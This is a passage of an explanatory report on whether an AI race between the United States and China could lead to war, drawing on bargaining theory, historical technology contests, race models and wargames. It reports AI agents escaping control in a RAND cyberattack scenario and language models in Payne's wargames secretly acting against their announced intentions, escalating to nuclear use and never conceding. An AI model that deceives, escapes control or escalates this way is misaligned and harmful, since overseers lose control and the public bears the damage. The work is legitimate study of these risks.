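AI makes several of these problems worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, notes that satellite images can help outsiders estimate the size of a data centre but don't show which algorithms it runs or what a rival's AI can do. Those capabilities will become harder to judge as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer.

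Progress may also be sudden. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead could become a very large one before the other side can respond. The side that fell behind would then be in the same position as the state in the table whose later chance is 10 per cent. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people, could disarm a nuclear-armed rival. But a government that believed this was possible would have the same motive to attack.

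The leading state could try to remove that motive with a promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a great lead in AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that breaking such a promise might hurt the United States badly today but do it little harm once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The people who made the promise may also leave office, or change their minds once overwhelming power is within reach. Concern for its reputation would not restrain the United States much either. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

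Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases than about the worst one. In realistic cases, the Chinese government would not know for certain that a decisive lead was possible, that the United States was about to gain one, or that it would abuse that lead. War would be so damaging that a modest increase in China's confidence might prevent an attack. *Peaceful Uncertainty* reaches a similar result for power shifts in general. In its model, states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than in models where states know the shifts in advance.

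Rivals find it harder to strike a bargain when they are unsure who is stronger today, but a state that is unsure whether its rival will soon pull far ahead has less reason to attack. Inspections could therefore make an attack more likely if they showed that the rival was about to pull ahead. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain similarly became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted.

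States can also bargain over power itself. Thomas Chadefaux showed that shifts in power never lead to war between states that have complete information and can negotiate over the sources of their power. Demilitarised zones are one example of such a bargain, and a cap on training compute would be another. The cap would prevent the shift, so no state would have to rely on a rival's promise to behave well after it.

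Such a cap would reassure each side only if that side could see the other complying. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* describes a model, developed with Alexandre Debs, in which power shifts come from deliberate military investment. If rivals can see the investment, fear of attack deters a state from making it, and peace holds. If the investment can stay hidden, rivals may attack on suspicion, sometimes against a state that has invested nothing. Monteiro and Debs illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Similarly, a government that could run a secret AI programme might be attacked even if it had none.

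### Whether wars can be told apart from near misses

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) builds on Fearon's theory to argue that war is unpredictable in principle. The error term is the part of a statistical model that its variables leave unexplained. If rivals fight because of what they do not know about each other, observers are no better informed. The two governments can usually see anything an observer can and will already have allowed for it in their offers, so whatever leads them to war must be something they could not foresee. Bluffing makes prediction even harder, because a bluff works only if the bluffing state looks exactly like one that would fight.

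Gartzke compared this to poker. If every player always held the same cards and everyone knew them, nobody would bet. Players bet because they are uncertain, and a spectator can't know who will win the hand because of the same uncertainty.

Gartzke's worked example has two states in dispute over $100, each with an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A $20. It would cost B somewhere between nothing and, say, $50, with every figure equally likely, and only B knows the true figure. In his solution, A demands $75, the most that an opponent with average costs would concede. B fights if its costs are below average and gives way if they are above, so war and peace are equally likely. He concluded that the best predictions of which crises will become wars would be right about as often as chance. Researchers could still use theory to predict peace, by identifying the many pairs of states that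 have no quarrel or no means of fighting.

But it does not follow that the odds of war are even. A does best by demanding $65, which brings it $54.50 on average, compared with $52.50 if it demands $75. B rejects the $65 demand only if war would cost it less than $15, so the chance of war is 30 per cent. If war would cost A $40 instead of $20, A's best demand falls to $55 and the chance of war to 10 per cent. An observer still can't tell whether this particular B will fight, but can tell that war is three times as likely in the first crisis as in the second. Gartzke accepted that theory can show when war is more or less likely. His argument counts against predicting which crises will end in war, but much less against ranking them by risk.

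Shifts in power are another sign observers can look for. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimates the future strength of each state in a pair and uses the estimate as a proxy for what leaders expected at the time. The better a state's future chances of winning looked, the more likely the other state was to start a war against it. This is an association across many cases, and such associations have often predicted poorly where the next war will start.

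Gartzke thought that shifts in power explain few wars. If a state attacks because its rival is rising, it is hard to see why the fighting should stop before one side can no longer continue, and governments that foresee such a war will mostly avoid it. Powell saw more need to explain wars by shifts in power, because uncertainty does not explain long wars well. Some wars continue even after a few years of fighting, when each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and determination.

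### Misjudgement and domestic politics

Fearon deliberately left psychology and domestic politics out of his model, though he said they were doubtless important. The historian Geoffrey Blainey blamed overconfidence before wars on national moods that had no basis in fact. Even calm analysts with the same evidence can disagree when a question is hard enough, and Fearon suspected that this might matter more than military secrets. If secrets were the main problem, a leader whose opponent stood firm in a crisis should conclude that the opponent was stronger than expected, but Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way.

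Rivals can easily disagree in good faith about AI. Rendall and colleagues note that many experts expect AI to match people at most mental work within a decade, while a few think it already does. Advisers in Washington and Beijing could read the same research and reach opposite conclusions about who was winning.

Domestic politics can shrink the bargaining range because the range depends on the losses that decision-makers take into account. A leader who would gain from a victory while soldiers and taxpayers bore the losses will count only some of them. Powell also describes wars that start because factions within one country can't trust each other to share power or wealth. Those wars would not happen if each state acted as a single unit.

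Misjudgement can also make war less likely. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues expect many of them to dismiss it as science fiction. If they do, one country could come close to a decisive lead before anyone in a rival government had seriously considered trying to stop it.

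## How did earlier contests over strategic technologies end?

If rapid shifts in power are dangerous, wars should cluster around them. Researchers have looked for such clusters in the years when one great power overtakes another and in the periods when rivals arm against each other.

### Rising and ruling powers

In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory, arguing that a rising state is more likely to fight if it is dissatisfied with the international order. Supporters of the theory say the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war because it liked the existing order and so had little reason to fight.

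Supporters of power transition theory disagree about when the war comes. Organski thought the challenger attacks before it catches up, but in 1980 he and Jacek Kugler tested the theory more thoroughly and concluded that it attacks after overtaking. Twenty years later, supporters reported that the risk rises before the overtaking and falls afterwards. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of Steve Chan's book criticising the theory, Jack Levy pointed out that a challenger who attacks early will probably lose and would do better to wait, while the declining state has a motive to strike first. Levy added that researchers can't agree on how to measure dissatisfaction, so tests of the theory rarely include it. A forecaster who applied the theory to the United States and China would not know which was more likely to start a war, or whether the most dangerous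 years were still to come.

The best-known version of the idea comes from Graham Allison of Harvard, who named it "Thucydides's Trap" after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

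The share of cases that ended in war depends on which cases are included. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's project tried to include every case, but it had no agreed measure of national power and relied on the judgement of leading historians. MacDougall's (2017) review of Allison's book *Destined for War* found that the count of wars had changed from 11 in 15 cases to 12 in 16, and that the project had later swapped one peaceful case for another. The project's website also listed 14 further candidates, seven of which had led to war. Adding them all would lower the share of wars from 75 to 63 per cent.

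The count also can't show whether power transitions make war more likely, because it doesn't include the rate of war between great powers when no transition is under way. Some of the cases are very long, which by itself raises the share that include a war. The rivalry between the Habsburgs and the Ottoman Empire counts as one case, with wars from 1526 to 1699, and few neighbouring empires of that period would have stayed at peace for so long. Other explanations fit the list about as well. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* sorts the same 16 cases by whether alliances were involved, and finds war in nine of the ten cases with alliances and in three of the six without.

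Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, concluded that flaws of this kind make the findings useless as a guide to US-Chinese relations. That goes a little too far, since a list of 12 wars is a fair reason to pay attention to shifts in power. But the list can't support a forecast of a 75 per cent chance of war, especially as both cases since 1945 ended peacefully. The project's criteria would also miss most wars, since by its own count only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet them.

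### Arms races

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported that disputes between great powers nearly always led to war if the two sides had been arming quickly beforehand, and almost never did otherwise. He measured an arms race by multiplying the two sides' rates of military growth, so that the result would be high only when both were expanding at the same time.

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) could not reproduce the finding. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) then compared the competing measures of arms races and lists of disputes. Miller (2025) reported the figures from all three studies and ran a new test on confrontations between strategic rivals.

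| Study | Disputes amid an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Most of Wallace's supporting evidence came from the two world wars, which he split into pairs of countries, so that a single war between coalitions counted many times. The difference between the two columns could easily be due to chance in Diehl's data, but not in Sample's or Miller's.

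The later studies suggest that a dispute is two to three times as likely to become a war if it follows an arms race. But about three-quarters of the disputes that followed arms races did not become wars, and in Miller's data 180 of the 200 wars began without a mutual build-up. The figures also do not show that arming causes war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, hostility led rivals both to arm and to fight.

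### The Anglo-German naval race

The naval race between Britain and Germany was largely over before the First World War began, although it is the usual example of an arms race that led to war. Germany started building a battle fleet in 1898 under its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that older ones lost much of their value. Britain had the most old battleships, so this gave Germany a chance to catch up. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year, and Britain responded in 1909 by ordering eight.

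Talks in 1912 failed because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain refused. By then the German army was competing with the navy for money. Britain had won the naval race by early 1913, when Tirpitz said he could accept 16 British battleships for every 10 German ones. A careful observer might have predicted that outcome, since Britain depended on its navy for survival and Germany also had to pay for a huge army.

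War came the following year, over Serbia and then Belgium. The naval race had helped push Britain towards France and Russia, although historians disagree about how much the race contributed to the war. A dataset that records only "arms race, then war" omits that one side had already given up the race. An AI race could also end with one country accepting second place while the rivalry continued over something else.

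### Western export controls on the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries. Japan joined later. The members agreed on lists of restricted goods without a treaty, and each government enforced the lists on its own companies.

The Soviet Union obtained restricted technology despite the controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied it with equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers. Soviet intelligence ran a large programme to steal Western designs, and Soviet engineers copied IBM's computers. The allies also quarrelled over how much to restrict. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but dropped the attempt within months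 after European governments refused to comply.

Yet Soviet chip-making remained years behind until the Soviet Union collapsed. It is hard to tell how much of the lag CoCom caused, because central planning also held Soviet industry back, and copying foreign machines kept it at least one generation behind.

In other cases, denial usually delayed a determined state without stopping it. The United States cut Britain off from nuclear information in 1946, and Britain tested a bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union withdrew its experts from China in 1960, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In 1976, however, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium under American pressure. South Korea depended on American troops for its defence, so the United States could threaten to withhold much more than technology. The United States has no comparable leverage over China.

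Delaying a rival can also be enough. The Soviet Union collapsed before it caught up in microelectronics, and CoCom disbanded in 1994 because its target no longer existed. Whether denying a rival technology works therefore depends partly on how long the contest lasts. If the contest for leadership in AI lasts only a few years, delaying a rival by that long could matter as much as stopping it.

### The American-Japanese chip dispute

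In the mid-1980s Japanese companies took most of the world market for memory chips, and Intel, which had pioneered them, stopped making them. American producers accused Japanese rivals of selling below cost and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan. The American producers' supporters in Washington argued that the U.S. military would come to depend on foreign suppliers.

The two governments signed an agreement in 1986. Japan promised to stop the underpriced sales, and a confidential side letter set out an expectation that foreign companies would have 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. In 1987 the United States decided that Japan was not complying and put 100 per cent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. The governments renewed the agreement in 1991, and the foreign share reached 20 per cent at the end of 1992.

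American companies regained the lead in world chip sales soon afterwards, though the agreement may have contributed little to this. They had moved into microprocessors, while South Korean companies took over much of the memory market from Japan. The agreement raised the price of memory chips, which probably helped the South Korean companies.

In this contest, the world's two largest economies competed seriously over a strategic technology, and neither considered force. Japan relied on the United States to protect it and to buy a large share of its exports, so it had strong reasons to settle. Compliance was fairly easy to check, because prices and market shares are measurable. Even so, within a year the United States accused Japan of breaking the deal. A bargain over AI between the United States and China would have to survive similar accusations without an alliance to limit the damage.

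### Governments, firms and researchers

A government that wants to deny a technology to a rival first has to control its own companies, which may resist. Jade Leung's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, treats this struggle as a regular pattern in what Leung calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy and also affect national security. At each stage of such a technology's life, the state, firms and researchers have their own goals, resources and constraints, which sometimes lead them to cooperate and sometimes bring them into conflict.

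Leung tested the model on the history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States, and found that it captured much of what happened. Applied to AI, the model predicted that laws would increasingly constrain AI companies, governments would press them harder to serve national defence, researchers would lose political influence, and states would exert more control through tools such as export controls. The last prediction has come true for advanced chips. The prediction about researchers went against opinion at the time, because staff protests at AI companies had recently made researchers look powerful.

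States tend to seek control of strategic technologies, but they don't always get it. The American government had great influence over aerospace because it was the main customer. It had less success controlling cryptography. It restricted exports of strong encryption by classifying it as a weapon, and in 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials unlock encrypted calls. But companies wanted to sell secure products abroad, and researchers published encryption software that anyone could copy. The government gave up on Clipper and had lifted most of its export limits by 2000.

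Officials can find AI data centres as easily as aircraft factories, but they can't take back a published model, just as they couldn't take back published encryption software. It is therefore safer to predict that states will try to control AI than that they will succeed, and they are more likely to succeed with chips than with published models.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have also used force to stop a rival from acquiring a technology. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international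 condemnation did not appear to deter attackers.

The case histories suggest that fear of the consequences deters attacks more than the statistical results indicate. Fuhrmann's later survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, attributes American restraint towards China and North Korea partly to the expected military consequences, and Indian restraint towards Pakistan partly to fear of condemnation. Attacks are rare, so a statistical test can easily miss a deterrent that shows up in the documents.

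Of these cases, the American deliberations over China came closest to a preventive attack by one great power on another. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations weighed bombing raids and sabotage between 1960 and 1964. American officials also asked whether the Soviet Union would help, but the Soviets weren't interested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

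A State Department study argued against attacking China to stop it from getting a nuclear bomb. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the study concluded that the United States would still be far stronger than a nuclear-armed China and would not need to change its policy. In bargaining terms, the expected shift in power was too small to justify a war. By September 1964 Secretary of State Dean Rusk regarded a Chinese test as inevitable, according to McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). China tested its bomb the next month. Officials would find it harder to reach a similar judgement about AI if they believed that the winner would gain a decisive and lasting advantage.

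In 1981 Israel bombed and destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, and France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme any further. But Iraq then put much more money and staff into a secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Osirak had been under international safeguards when Israel attacked, but inspections had not reassured Israel enough to prevent the raid.

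Iran provides a rare chance to check a published forecast. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) judged an attack less likely than press coverage implied, mainly because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. They also thought an attack would probably fail, because Iran had spread out its facilities and might have hidden some.

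No attack came for 13 years. In 2024 Israel and Iran fired directly at each other, which created the kind of history that Fuhrmann and Kreps had said was missing. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026. The conditional forecast holds up fairly well, but an analyst relying on it in 2012 could not have foreseen the clashes of 2024.

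Their doubts about whether an attack would work are harder to assess. The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged sites. But the agency does not know where the remaining plant is. It also cannot verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran says talks on inspections can't go ahead while the United States threatens more attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency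 that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The strikes have delayed the programme so far, but they have also left outsiders knowing much less about it.

Nearly all the targets of such attacks have been much weaker than their attackers, and no great power has bombed another's nuclear facilities in peacetime. The Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of being attacked grows as it approaches a bomb and drops sharply once it has one. There are exceptions. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear programme, but the Allies were already fighting Germany. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles at the Dimona reactor in Israel, a stronger and nuclear-armed state, but missed. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test. This pattern suggests that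 an open attack on American or Chinese data centres is unlikely outside a war, but a government may still consider one, as the Soviet Union did.

### Missing cases

All these records leave out contests that ended before anyone noticed them. Suppose that since 1500 another 24 rising powers had settled with ruling powers so early that no historian wrote about a rivalry. Allison's 12 wars would then be 12 out of 40 cases, or 30 per cent, and the error would not be visible in his case file. The arms-race studies have a similar gap, because they include a race only if it produced a militarised dispute.

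Fuhrmann and Kreps reduced the problem by including attacks that governments considered and rejected, but they had to rely on what governments had disclosed. More than thirty years passed before historians could describe the American deliberations over China in detail, and other near misses may still be secret. Cases in which nobody proposed an attack are even harder to study. For example, Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear programme, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two countries had not fought a major war.

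When settlements are missing from the record, conflict looks more common than it is, and people designing an AI agreement can't learn from the terms on which earlier rivals settled. The record of AI disputes will probably have the same bias. A new chip ban is public from the day it takes effect, but if American and Chinese officials quietly agree to leave each other's data centres alone, researchers may not hear of it for decades.

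## What do models and wargames of an AI race predict?

No earlier contest closely resembles the one over AI, so some researchers study it with models and wargames. In a model, they specify what each government would gain from racing or holding back, then work out what a rational government would do. In a wargame, people or, more recently, language models play the roles, and the researchers observe what they choose.

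### Two sets of payoffs

Suppose that the United States and China each choose once between restraint and racing, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are the payoffs to one of them, and higher is better. In a prisoner's dilemma they might be:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This government restrains | 3 | 1 |
| This government races | 4 | 2 |

Racing brings 1 more whatever the rival does, so both governments race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

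In an assurance game, which is another name for the Stag Hunt, two of the numbers change places:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This government restrains | 4 | 1 |
| This government races | 3 | 2 |

If a government thinks its rival will show restraint with probability q, the expected value of restraint is 4q + 1(1 − q) and that of racing is 3q + 2(1 − q). Restraint is the better choice if q is above one half. If showing restraint alone were much worse, say −5 instead of 1, q would have to be above seven-eighths, which illustrates Jervis's point about the fear of exploitation.

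The payoff tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in whether a government prefers winning a race to having no race, and game theory can't determine which it prefers. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If the game is played only once, this can be true with the assurance payoffs but not with those of the prisoner's dilemma.

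### Where the payoffs come from

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the American research organisation RAND, builds the payoffs from a few simpler quantities. In its model, two identical countries race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the danger of misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

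Before counting c, a country that accelerates alone gains

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, which are invented figures. The gain is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, and one country's payoffs are:

| Outcome | Shared cost of 2 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6.0 | 6.0 |
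| This country races alone | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Both race | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| This country restrains alone | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Raising the harm from a race from 2 to 3 turns the dilemma into an assurance game, but it may not stop the race. Racing always improves a country's prospects by 2.4, and it adds the harm of 3 only if the rival would have held back. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if a country is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back (3q > 2.4, where q is the probability that it does). For a 50 per cent chance to be enough, the harm would have to be twice the gain. Two governments could both come to believe that a race would leave them worse off, and still race because neither trusted the other enough.

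Part of this result depends on the RAND model's assumption that a single racer brings the full harm on everyone, even if the cautious country gets to AGI first. If only an AGI built by a racing country caused harm, holding back would reduce the danger even against a racer, and if the harm were large enough, restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

### Repeated choices

Governments can revise their plans as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round. The game ends when AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. Until then, both countries benefit from ordinary progress in AI.

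The threat of retaliation can discourage racing because nobody knows which round will bring AGI. If two players know that a prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds, each will race in the tenth, when the other can no longer retaliate. Neither then has anything to lose by racing in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Suppose each country restrains until the other races, and after that races for good. Restraint is easier to sustain if:

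- joint restraint brings larger interim benefits than joint racing;
- racing alone doesn't bring a large windfall or greatly improve the chance of being first;
- the advantage of being first is moderate;
- AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round.

An example shows how much the last condition matters. The shared cost stays at 2, so a single game would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round before AGI, a country gets 1 if both restrain themselves, 0.5 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it restrains itself alone. Both countries do best to keep restraining themselves if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but each does better to break the agreement if the chance is 70 per cent. The same two governments could therefore keep an agreement while AGI looked distant and abandon it once AGI looked close, even if their goals had not changed.

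Retaliation also requires each side to notice when the other speeds up. In every version of the model, a country that expects its rival to race wants to race too, so Abraham and colleagues regard verification as essential even when both sides would prefer restraint.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a single game between the United States and China in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but each side does best by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry less stable, as does adding "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes risks that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. The two papers' findings differ on whether repetition helps, but in both the prospects for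 cooperation improve when the shared danger is large.

Abraham and colleagues list many assumptions that their results may depend on. In their model, the two countries have the same payoffs and agree about the risks, and companies do what their governments tell them. They note that China may care less about building the most advanced models than about spreading AI through its economy. In that case, being first would be worth less to China, and only the United States might have a reason to race alone.

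### Close races and distant ones

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out to be safe. At maximum enmity, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

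When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team's safety level is the spread of capabilities divided by the number of teams times enmity. When everyone knows everything, the winner's safety level is its lead over the next team divided by enmity. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity at its maximum, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

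| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more information both make the race more dangerous. Information adds to the danger because a leader who learns that its lead is tiny drops almost all its safety measures to stay ahead.

This complicates the case for transparency. In the RAND model, restraint depends on each side seeing whether the other is complying. In *Racing to the Precipice*, seeing how capable the other side is makes the race more dangerous. An inspector who visits a data centre may well learn both. But more information need not be harmful. Abraham and colleagues cite later work by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) on promoting cooperation in races by changing what the racers know.

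The Armstrong model also implies that when the teams know each other's capabilities, a closer race is never safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that the effect of a closer race depends on how hostile the racers are. In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn how to make the technology safer, or it can deploy either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides.

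If the two states are only moderately hostile, or one is so far behind that even recklessness would hardly help, the state behind does not cut corners on safety. The danger then rises if that state catches up. But if hostility is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it will cut corners for a chance of winning, and the leader may take more risks in response. The danger then falls if the state behind catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race, in which the runner most tempted to take a short cut is near the leader but not quite close enough to win without it. A runner level with the leader can win honestly, and one far behind gives up.

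China, whose developers are only months behind, is a capable laggard. If hostility between the two countries is high enough, policies that keep China slightly behind could be more dangerous than letting it catch up or leaving it too far behind to do so. The model doesn't specify how much hostility is enough, and nobody has measured it for these two governments.

Safety research can also increase the total risk in this model, because a modest improvement may lead a state to deploy a dangerous version that it would otherwise have held back. Larger improvements reduce the risk. The problem is smaller between bitter enemies, who are already willing to deploy dangerous versions.

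### Games with people

A formal model takes the players' beliefs as given, whereas a game with people can show what those beliefs are and how they affect decisions. *Intelligence Rising*, a board game about the future of AI, typically has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and its designers have tried to shorten it without success.

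The facilitators looked back on 43 games played over four years and found several recurring patterns. In most games, teams spied on one another and used cyberattacks. Companies raced each other. Players negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so no single winner emerged. This last pattern may not hold outside the games, because a game's rules largely determine how fast a team can catch up.

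RAND runs shorter exercises, in which 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and experience, meet for two hours with no preparation. In many of the sessions they play senior members of the US National Security Council, respond to a crisis over two turns and recommend a course of action to the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis that begins with intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

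Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Experienced people who had read the same briefing therefore disagreed about the value of being first and the size of the shared danger, the two quantities that decide the outcome in the RAND model. This is a problem for any forecast that assigns "the United States" a single set of payoffs.

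*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of another RAND scenario, in which players faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that had escaped control. In the second turn they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. A real government might have to act before it knew who was responsible, and could retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

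Nobody in these exercises plays China, so they can't show how Beijing would react. A game with both sides can reveal misunderstandings that neither would notice alone. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

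None of these games can measure how likely a crisis is. Every run of the RAND scenario begins with a Chinese crash programme because the designers wrote one into it. The games are also a poor guide to how often governments would choose a given response. Suppose players recommended sabotage in three of six runs. Even if those runs were a fair sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent. But they are not a fair sample, because games push players towards action in a way that real life doesn't, as League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. Real leaders can often put off a decision, while players who have set aside time for a game want to act.

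Smith and colleagues instead use games to collect the questions players ask, the capabilities they wish they had and the plans they find missing. They think games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter in a problem. For instance, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise on biological risk that produced proposals for better disease surveillance and for monitoring the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. Such results can be valuable even if the crisis in the scenario never happens.

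### Games played by language models

Language models can play a wargame far more often than people can, which allows larger samples. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

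Both sides sent nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games, depending on the model. No model ever chose any of the eight forms of concession available, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games and lost every game. With one, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the games. It was involved in all-out nuclear war twice, both times after an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

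These results come from three language models given particular instructions. Payne reports that earlier research found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-Chinese crisis. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and governments make concessions in crises, so players who never concede represent them poorly.

Payne also takes the games as evidence for power transition theory, because the model playing the rising state always generated the argument that it had to act before its chance passed. But according to one model's output, the scenario included an explicit warning that the opportunity might not come again. Language models are also trained on a large body of writing about strategy, so when one produces a theory's reasoning, it may be repeating its training data, which is not evidence that leaders think the same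 way.

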